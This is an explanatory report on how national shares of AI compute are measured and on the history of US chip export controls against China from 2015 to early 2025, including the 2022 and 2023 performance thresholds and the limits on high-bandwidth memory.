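# US concern over which country will hold the most AI compute by 2028

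## What AI compute is and how a country's share is counted

AI compute is the processing capacity that specialised chips provide for training and running artificial-intelligence models. Since 2022 the United States has treated it as a matter of national security and has restricted sales of the best chips to China. By 2026 much of the debate in Washington focused on 2028 as the year by which an American lead must be secure. But each country's share of compute is hard to measure. In figures from a single research institute, China's share of the world total ranges from about 5% to 15%, depending on what one counts and when.

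### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a neural network, which contains a very large set of numbers called parameters. A computer multiplies these by numbers that represent text or an image. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition, and most of the multiplications can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor has a few dozen cores that can run varied instructions quickly. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 is less versatile, but it has thousands of small arithmetic units that work simultaneously.

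Training sets a model's parameters. The model predicts the next token (a fragment of text), and the software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Running the trained model, called inference, produces an answer token by token without changing the parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token and inference takes two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible working rate for an H100, would need about 475 years to do this. Twenty thousand of them would need about nine days, if the links between them are fast enough that no chip waits long for another's results.

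Inference takes far less computation per token than training, but it continues for as long as people use the model. It also needs a lot of memory. At one byte each, 100 billion parameters fill 100 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so even a single conversation with such a model occupies more than one. The chips must also reread the parameters from memory for each new token. Designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle most of the time.

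In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, and it produced most of the national figures below. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts of electric power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Chips account for only about half of the power an AI data centre draws, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The rest is overhead in the servers, the network and the building.

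Very few companies can make this hardware. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips but has no factory of its own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them and does the advanced packaging that joins processor to memory. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print the circuit patterns, and is the only maker of machines for the finest patterns. The high-bandwidth memory comes mainly from two Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, followed by the American firm Micron. Google, Amazon and AMD design alternatives to Nvidia's chips but rely on the same factories and memory makers. Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative, the Ascend. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the build-out, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to add. For the next few years,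 therefore, more chips for one country will largely mean fewer for others.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much for a plain tally to mean a great deal. China has received 18% of the world's AI chips since 2022 by number, but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that retells Epoch AI's data. Analysts therefore convert any stock of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak rate of arithmetic:

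H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit rate ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit rate)

"8-bit" means each number takes up eight binary digits, a coarse format that is good enough for much AI work. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate for chips that cannot use this format.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the US tightened its export rules in October 2023. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought about 1,495,000 H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Its figures imply that an H20 performs operations at 0.1496 times the rate of an H100, so those chips amount to about 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

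H100e figures are a fair guide to who can train large models and a rougher guide to who can run them at scale. The conversion counts an H20 as less than a sixth of an H100, but ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably more powerful at running a finished model because of its high memory bandwidth. The conversion also undervalues the newest Nvidia chips. On a separate Epoch AI index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in long, multi-step tasks, Nvidia's GB300 is worth eight of the older H200s, a much wider gap than in peak arithmetic. However, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that in a check against a real model, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput that the index predicts. The two errors affect national shares in opposite directions, since China holds a great many H20s and the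 newest chips go mostly to American buyers.

The world had between 15 and 20 million H100 equivalents of AI compute around the start of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the total had already passed 15 million, and ChinaTalk cites a later Epoch AI total of 20 million.

### Location, destination, owner, user

One way to measure a country's share of AI compute is to count the chips located there. Epoch AI keeps a list of known AI supercomputers, which are large groups of linked AI chips. In May 2025, the United States held about three-quarters of the listed supercomputers' combined performance and China held 15%. The list depends on what companies and governments reveal. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who charted the same data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure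 is so opaque. China's share could still be below 15%, because the list also misses supercomputers in other countries.

Another way to estimate a country's share is to track chip shipments. In October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates that combine customs records with data on domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

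Changes between the two dates may explain some of the fall in China's share from 15% to 10%, but not all of it. Banyan Hill puts the American share of new compute at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. That should have raised the American share of the total, yet it is three points lower. Other countries hold about 18% in the trade data but only 10% in the count of known clusters, which suggests that the list of clusters is missing a good deal of hardware outside the United States and China. Figures also go out of date quickly, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

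Counting by owner gives China its lowest share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American firms (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70%. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, around a quarter of the total. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including it would raise China's share of a world stock of 20 million from just over 5% to somewhat above 8%, or to between roughly 6.5% and 13% across the range. The world total would stay the same because Nvidia's sales of those chips are already counted in it.

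Ownership is also a poor guide to use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Counting by use instead of ownership barely changes the American total, because the main companies they rent from are also American, but it changes China's considerably. ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute Chinese users can access, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and estimated 2.8 million H100e, about an eighth of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

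A colleague at the same publication also reached 2.8 million, starting from the workloads and without having seen the other result. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* finds that Chinese training and inference need at least 558,000 H100e, then assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are in use at any given moment, which gives 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the article allows for anything from 10% in use, which would give 5.6 million, to 30%, which would give 1.9 million.

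### One data centre, three countries

If an American cloud company installed 20,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the Malaysian state of Johor and leased them all to a Chinese AI developer, the building would hold about 50,000 H100e, since each B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s. Chinese companies do rent American chips in Malaysia, as iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) describes. The article cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which put remote access to foreign data centres at about 24% of China's capacity by the end of 2026.

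| Count by | Country that gets the 50,000 H100e | US share of the world | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | about 75% (known clusters, May 2025) | 15% |
| Destination of shipments | Malaysia | 72% (since 2022) | about 10% |
| Owner | United States | over 70% (five firms alone, end of 2025) | just over 5% |
| User | China | no comparable estimate | about an eighth (ChinaTalk) |

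Location and destination match here only because the chips stay where the seller sent them. If someone moved the servers to Shenzhen, they would be in China, but Malaysia's import records would still show them arriving in Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets this gap as a possible sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's shares by destination also rely on customs records, so they have some of the same problem.

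Which count to use depends on the concern. Estimating what Chinese laboratories could train requires a count by user, which is the hardest to make because cloud companies seldom disclose who their customers are or how much each one rents. Counts by owner and by location are more relevant to leverage, because the American owner in Johor could end the lease, and the Malaysian government could inspect the building or cut off its power. However, Liu and Turobov (2026) conclude in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a firm's headquarters nor the place where the work is done is enough on its own to establish government control. The two measures can also give very different results. Switzerland has nine positions in the AI supply chain by headquarters and one by territory, while Vietnam has one by headquarters and four by territory.

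The same split exists on a much larger scale in the Persian Gulf. Under the US chip deal with the United Arab Emirates, the Emirati company G42 keeps 20% of the chips and American companies get the rest, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. If compute is counted by location, any of those chips installed in data centres in Abu Dhabi count towards the Emirates' share, whoever owns them.

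### Planned clusters

Some rankings also give Gulf states totals that no method of counting real chips could produce. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the Texas data-centre company TRG Datacenters, places the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million H100e, Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million and China seventh with 400,000. The press reported the ranking, for instance in The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025).

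The Emirati figure is larger than the world's stock at the start of 2026. It also clashes with TRG's statement that the country has about 188,000 AI chips, since each chip would have to match 123 H100s. The figure is so high because TRG used Epoch AI's list of clusters, which includes projects that nobody has built. Epoch AI lists a campus in Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100e, planned for 2030, and a second phase of OpenAI's Stargate UAE project at 2.5 million, planned for 2029. Those two entries make up 97% of TRG's total for the country. Epoch AI notes that both figures are very rough guesses from the stated power capacity, and since Stargate UAE is part of the same campus, adding them probably counts some of the capacity twice. Saudi Arabia's total comes almost entirely from three entries planned for 2028 to 2031, two of which are phases of a single campus at Neom. The American total of 39.7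 million has the same problem and probably includes a rumoured Meta campus, listed at 20 million H100e, which Epoch AI marks as unlikely.

China's 400,000 H100e is less than the 460,000 that ChinaTalk estimates the country bought legally from foreign suppliers alone. Chinese companies publish little about the compute they have and even less about what they plan to build, so a list that combines working and planned machines understates China's share of both. The Federal Reserve staff charted planned clusters separately and left China out of that chart because they lacked information.

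## How chips became a security concern, 2015 to 2022

US concern about China's computing power began with supercomputers, which scientists use to simulate physical processes. The major nuclear powers stopped test explosions in the 1990s and have relied on simulation since. To simulate an explosion, a program divides the material into millions of small cells, calculates the pressure, temperature and motion in each one, and repeats the calculation for each tiny fraction of a second. Rounding errors build up over so many steps, so the simulations need very precise numbers, usually 64-bit, while AI can use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

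### Supercomputers and the Entity List

China's Tianhe-2 became the fastest known computer in the world in 2013, and it ran on processors from the American company Intel. Its peak speed was 54 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Its operators planned to raise that to 110 petaflops during 2015 with more Intel chips, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*.

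In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed an export licence to supply certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel applied and the department refused. The refusal became public the following April in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the Commerce Department's export controls, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. In February 2015 it added China's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used American parts to build the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", according to BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity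 List* (2015). BIS gave no evidence for this in the notice. It said it would judge each licence application for the four institutions on its merits, which left room for some sales. It set a stricter policy, a presumption of denial, for seven people and firms it listed the same day for supporting the Haqqani network, a militant group.

The Register predicted that the ban would speed up China's own processor industry, and said a shell company could still buy Intel's chips on the open market. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a new Chinese machine with Chinese-designed processors, became the world's fastest supercomputer. The ban did not prompt the development of those processors, which had started long before, but it had failed to keep China from building a top-ranked machine.

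The next listings came in May 2019, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment. The law firm Thompson Hine's *Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd. and 68 Affiliates Added to BIS Entity List* (2019) lists affiliates in 26 destinations, from Belgium to Vietnam. The bureau gave the general reason that Huawei had acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. The criminal case behind the listing concerned sanctions on Iran and had little to do with computing.

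A month later, BIS listed five Chinese organisations because of their work on exascale supercomputers, which run at a thousand petaflops or more. One was Sugon, a supercomputer maker that had publicly acknowledged having military customers. Another, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff. In October 2019 BIS listed companies that sold AI, including SenseTime and Megvii (face recognition) and iFlytek (speech recognition), because of their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

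Huawei's case also exposed a weakness in the list. Huawei designed many of its own chips and paid TSMC to make them in Taiwan, and US export law did not cover most goods that foreign companies made abroad. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) therefore extended the foreign direct product rule, which puts an item made outside the United States under US control if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

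In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) listed seven more supercomputing organisations. They included the centre in Wuxi that houses TaihuLight, the Shanghai institute that designed its processor, and Phytium, a chip designer in Tianjin. Every measure up to this point had applied only to named buyers, but it became harder to tell which buyers mattered.

### The turn to AI

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a development plan for AI. It called for China to match the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Much of the plan was economic, but it alarmed Washington partly because of a separate policy, military-civil fusion, by which the Chinese government tries to remove the barriers between civilian research and industry and the armed forces. Such sharing makes a list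 of forbidden customers less effective, because if a Chinese cloud company buys a thousand processors for speech recognition and lends some of them to a military laboratory, the American exporter has little chance of finding out.

American technology companies work for the military too. Google analysed drone footage for the Pentagon from 2017, then let the contract lapse after its staff protested. American officials argued that a Chinese company would not have been free to refuse such work.

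Many supercomputers of the 2010s used graphics processors, so the same Nvidia products served weapons simulation and AI. Nvidia then began to design chips for AI, adding hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in a single step, in 2017. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, and their 64-bit speed every 2.05 to 3.79 years. By 2022, a limit written for nuclear simulation would have covered different chips from a limit written for AI.

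Then came evidence that compute decides a good deal of how capable a model is. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

The relation holds if the model and its training data grow in suitable proportion. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. A thousand times the compute cuts it by about 29%. The same curve held over more than seven orders of magnitude, which gave laboratories a way to predict what a larger model would achieve before they paid for it. A few months later OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3 could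 translate, answer questions and write simple code without separate training for each task.

For governments, this meant that a country with more chips could expect better models. However, the curve describes only how compute improves text prediction, so it can't be used to estimate how much compute a better radar or targeting system would require.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared for competition in AI and could lose its lead to China. It recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips, and it wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to deny China the most advanced lithography machines. The commission was still aiming for a lead of fixed size, and it put more weight on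 the tools for making chips than on the chips themselves.

### Why compute became the point of control

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University researcher who later advised the White House on AI, described machine learning in 2020 as a triad of data, algorithms and computing power. Skilled people are a fourth ingredient, because they are needed to combine the other three. A government that wants to slow a rival has to work out which of these it can withhold.

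Data is a poor target for restrictions. Anyone can copy it at almost no cost, much of what language models learn from is on the public internet, and China produces huge amounts of its own. Algorithms are little better, because researchers publish most of their ideas and engineers who change jobs take the unpublished ones with them. A government can refuse visas to foreign researchers, but the United States depends on those researchers. The White House's September 2022 technology strategy aimed to attract talent, and in the speech that set it out, the president's national security adviser called for making it easier for foreign scientists to stay.

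China also had plenty of everything AI needs except chips. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) attribute its rise in AI partly to a large scientific workforce, abundant data and a vast home market.

Compute differs from the other inputs to AI because it consists of physical hardware. Customs officers can count chips, manufacturers can refuse to make them, and a chip in use by one laboratory is unavailable to another. Large numbers of chips need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide. Because so few companies can make advanced chips, a handful of governments can stop the supply. Chips also become outdated quickly, so a country that loses access keeps what it has bought but falls further behind with each new generation.

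Even then, there were good objections to controlling chips. Better algorithms let a laboratory reach the same result with less compute, so a limit on chips becomes less effective over time unless the rival's needs grow faster. A processor worth thousands of dollars is small enough to smuggle in a suitcase, and a customer can rent one over a network without importing anything. A ban also gives the target a strong reason to build its own industry, as The Register had warned in 2015. These problems don't make compute harder to control than data or ideas, but they do mean that a control on chips is likely to delay a rival, and that its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what each side does in the meantime.

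### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the change in strategy on 16 September 2022 at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organisation that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. In the speech, published by the White House as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said three families of technology would matter most in the coming decade: computing (including microelectronics, quantum systems and AI), biotechnology and clean energy. He placed export controls under the third of his four "pillars", protecting existing advantages.

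He said the United States had to revisit its old premise of keeping "relative" advantages in key technologies. It had used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". "That is not the strategic environment we ..." he said. In the most fundamental fields, including advanced processors and memory, he said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

Sullivan gave a second reason for confidence in export controls. Earlier that year, the United States and its allies had cut Russia off from advanced technology after it invaded Ukraine, and he said that Russia now had to put dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that controls could keep a technology from an adversary, and could also harm the adversary and over time weaken its forces on the battlefield. But the comparison makes the case for controls on China look stronger than it is, because Russia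 imports nearly all its advanced electronics, while China has a large chip industry and, as Sullivan said of the competitor he had in mind, nearly limitless resources to commit.

The sliding scale had a precedent in the 1990s, when the US government limited computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, and raised the limit as ordinary computers got faster. According to The Register, Michael Hayden, who took over the National Security Agency in 1999, later wrote that he had argued for looser limits. The agency wanted faster computers than its targets had, but it bought them from American companies, and the limits were hurting those companies abroad. Hayden judged a healthy industry more important than a speed advantage over any one country.

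His argument applies equally to Nvidia, which earned a large part of its data-centre revenue in China and spent it on the next generation of chips. The Biden administration responded by supporting the industry directly. A month before the speech, the president had signed a law that provided $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research. However, most of that money was for factories, which chip designers such as Nvidia do not have.

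Under a sliding scale, last year's best chip becomes legal to export once a better one appears. If officials instead want the largest possible lead, as Sullivan put it, they have no reason to raise the limit, and the gap between the limit and the best chip widens without any new decision. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for 16-bit arithmetic, the best chip after five years would be about 11 times as fast as a fixed limit allows. Sullivan did not say how to measure the lead, and his examples concerned how advanced the chips were. The later argument about which country will hold the most compute is also about how many chips each country has.

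### The rule of 7 October 2022

In late August 2022, before Sullivan's speech, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Three weeks after the speech, BIS issued a general rule without first asking for comments. Jin and colleagues call the rule a decisive shift because it directly targeted the compute behind advanced AI.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), opens with the reasons for the controls. BIS said China was using advanced computing and AI to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming, electronic warfare and signals intelligence. It said China was also using supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other weapons. BIS also cited AI surveillance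 of Chinese citizens, and a forecast by US intelligence agencies that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. It did not cite AI-enabled hacking, which later became a leading argument for controls. BIS linked the nuclear weapons work to the two Tianhe computers, but named no specific system in its claims about AI on the battlefield.

**Chip factories.** The rule restricted supplies to any factory in China that makes advanced chips, which BIS defined by three limits:

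- logic chips with non-planar transistors (which stand up from the surface of the silicon) or from a manufacturing process of the 16/14-nanometre class or finer
- NAND memory, the kind in solid-state drives, with 128 or more layers
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, a measure of how closely the circuit lines lie together

Exporters needed a licence to send any item covered by US export law, even an ordinary spare part, if they knew it would be used to develop or produce chips at such a factory. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories, but would decide case by case for factories whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. This helped the Korean companies that make memory in China. The DRAM limit also matters for AI, because high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAM.

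American citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed a licence to help advanced Chinese chip factories with goods that US export law did not cover. An American engineer could no longer service a Dutch or Japanese machine in one of these factories without permission. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

Congress had given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power to control Americans' support for foreign weapons of mass destruction, but the controls generally applied only to people who knew they were providing such support. BIS argued that China's military-civil fusion makes the real use of a chip too hard to determine. It therefore gave notice that work for any advanced Chinese chip factory could support such weapons, and required a licence on that ground. Most of what these factories make goes into phones, computers and servers,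 so the provision is very broad for its stated purpose.

**AI chips.** A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions at once. The first concerned processing:

trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation ≥ 4,800

Later rules call this product total processing performance. Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on one scale, so 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second score the same as 300 trillion 16-bit operations. BIS counts the manufacturer's highest claimed rate, in whichever format gives the highest score. It excludes the higher rates that manufacturers advertise for data in which many of the numbers are zero.

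Nvidia's A100 performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. In 8-bit format it performs up to 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. That is only 4% above the limit of 4,800, so BIS very probably chose the limit with the A100 in mind.

In the 64-bit format used for nuclear simulation, the A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion operations a second, which gives it a score of 1,248, about a quarter of the limit. The chip exceeded the limit because of its speed at AI arithmetic. This supports Jin and colleagues' reading of the rule, even though many of BIS's stated reasons concerned weapons design.

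The second condition concerned interconnect speed, the total rate at which a chip can exchange data with chips other than its memory. The limit was 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, while many other uses need only one. The condition was presumably meant to spare ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale five days after the rule came out, scored above 4,800, but its interconnect was slow.

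| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second, trillions | Score (× 16) | Main link to other chips, gigabytes per second | Licence needed for China under the chip limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 2,000 | 300 | No |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 (2022) | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 (2023) | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No |
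| RTX 4090 (2022) | 330 | 5,280 | 64 | No |

Within about a month of the export rules, Nvidia announced the A800 for the Chinese market. It was an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The ordinary server connection added another 64, which still left the chip well below the limit. Its processing score of 4,992 was still high enough to meet the rules' other condition, but a chip needed a licence only if it met both.

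Slower links between chips lengthen a training run by less than they lengthen each transfer. A transfer takes one and a half times as long on an A800 as on an A100, but if a run on A100s spent a fifth of its time waiting for these transfers, the whole run would take only 10% longer on A800s (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1). Engineers can reduce the delay further by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, as Jin and colleagues note, so the limit on links did not keep China from training strong models.

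A new foreign direct product rule extended both conditions to chips made abroad. Without it, the chip limits would have achieved little, since TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan. The rule also stopped Chinese designers from having TSMC make chips above the limits for use in China.

**Supercomputers.** The rule also covered chips and other parts for any supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. This provision could apply to chips that passed the other tests. About 5,100 A800s reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits, so a supplier who knew that a customer would put that many in one hall might have needed a licence. But a buyer could spread them over several buildings, and BIS would have to prove what the supplier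 knew. BIS expected five extra licence applications a year from this provision, compared with 1,600 from the limits on chips. Nvidia sold the A800, and later the H800, to Chinese customers for about a year, until BIS dropped the interconnect condition in October 2023.

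## From limits on China to a plan for the world's chips, 2023 to early 2025

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the test that had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China. In the new rule, BIS conceded that some chips outside the old limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It also named cyber attacks among the military uses of advanced models, a reason it had not given in 2022.

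### Processing performance and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security removed interconnect speed from the test. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* attributes the change to public comments, newer technology and a review of the old rule. A data-centre chip with a high enough processing score, now officially called total processing performance, was controlled regardless of its interconnect speed. The scores were the same as under the 2022 rule, but the A800 now needed a licence because interconnect speed no longer counted.

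A limit on each chip's score has a gap of its own, because a buyer can wire together a larger number of weaker chips. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

BIS set the main density limit at 5.92, just below the A100's 6.04, as Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) points out. If a designer cut an A100 in half, each half would score 2,496 but still have a density of 6.04, because score and area shrink together. To escape the limit, the designer would have to cut the chip into quarters, which score 1,248, because the density limit applies only from a score of 1,600. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that BIS did not simply lower the old limit to 1,600 because that would also have caught gaming cards and discontinued data-centre chips, which officials did not want to control.

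For data-centre chips going to China, the two measures produced three outcomes:

- BIS would normally refuse a licence if the score was at least 4,800, or if the score was at least 1,600 and the density at least 5.92.
- Below those limits, the seller had to notify BIS if the score was at least 2,400 and the density at least 1.6, or if the score was at least 1,600 and the density at least 3.2. BIS then had 25 days to let the sale go ahead or demand a licence.
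- Anything weaker needed neither a licence nor a notice.

The rule covered chips for gaming and other consumer uses only if they scored 4,800 or more, and sellers of those chips could use the notice procedure.

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). That gives it a score of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its area is about 800 square millimetres, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 800, or about 19.8. The score and density are each more than three times the main limit.

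The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its score is 296 × 8 = 2,368, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 800, or 2.96. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia made it by cutting down the H100's silicon, so the score fell while the area stayed the same. The H20 was just weak enough to avoid even the notice. Nvidia designed two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, in the same way, and each of the three falls just below a different threshold.

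| Nvidia chip | Score | Area, mm² | Density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Licence |
| H100, H800 | 15,832 | about 800 | 19.8 | Licence |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,280 | 609 | 8.7 | Notice |
| H20 | 2,368 | about 800 | 2.96 | None (score below 2,400) |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | None (density below 3.2) |
| L2 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.25 | None (score below 1,600) |

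In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) revealed the three designs on 9 November, eight days before the rule took effect. They reported that one of them, the H20, was over 20% faster than the H100 at running a language model. The H20 is faster at this because it reads about 4 terabytes a second from memory, compared with about 3.35 for the H100. If a model's parameters fill 50 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of them for each token, an H20 can produce at most 80 tokens a second for a single user and an H100 at most 67. For training, where arithmetic is usually the limit, a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100. Because BIS no longer tested interconnect speed, Nvidia could also give the H20 the same interconnect speed as the H100, 900 gigabytes a second.

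The new limits thus held back training far more than inference, but that distinction was becoming less useful. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that inference has become central to training. In one common method, a model writes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is a form of inference, which the H20 does well.

Even so, the rule greatly lowered the limit on raw processing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, scored 23.6 times as high as the best chip China could buy under these thresholds. Under the 2022 limits, the ratio would have been 3.54. Both figures use the B300's 4-bit rate, which few developers yet used for training. At 8 bits, the B300 is about 15 times as fast as an H20.

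### Chinese buyers outside China

The 2022 limits on AI chips applied to shipments to China and Macau. BIS had since seen reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running them in data centres abroad. The October 2023 rule therefore required a licence for sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever the chips were delivered, so a Chinese cloud company's branch in Singapore could no longer buy H100s without one.

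BIS also extended the country limits to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, for which BIS would normally refuse a licence. The limits now also covered about twenty other countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for which it would normally grant one. BIS included this second group mainly to see who was buying.

Chinese developers could still legally rent foreign-owned chips. BIS asked cloud companies for comments on the problem but set no limit.

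### High-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory stacks sold separately. The limit covered any stack that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area. A stack of HBM3, the generation used on an H100, moves about 819 gigabytes a second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, so it moves about 7.4 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that HBM2, a standard then about eight years old, generally seems to remain exportable, while later generations do not. The foreign direct product rule extended the limit to memory made in Korea. The limit did not apply to memory already mounted on an AI chip, so Nvidia could go on selling the H20.

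The control matters because a processor without enough memory can't be finished as an AI chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that calculate) with eight memory stacks, so:

finished chips = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8)

If Huawei had two million dies and four million stacks, it could finish 500,000 chips before the stacks ran out, leaving half the dies unused.

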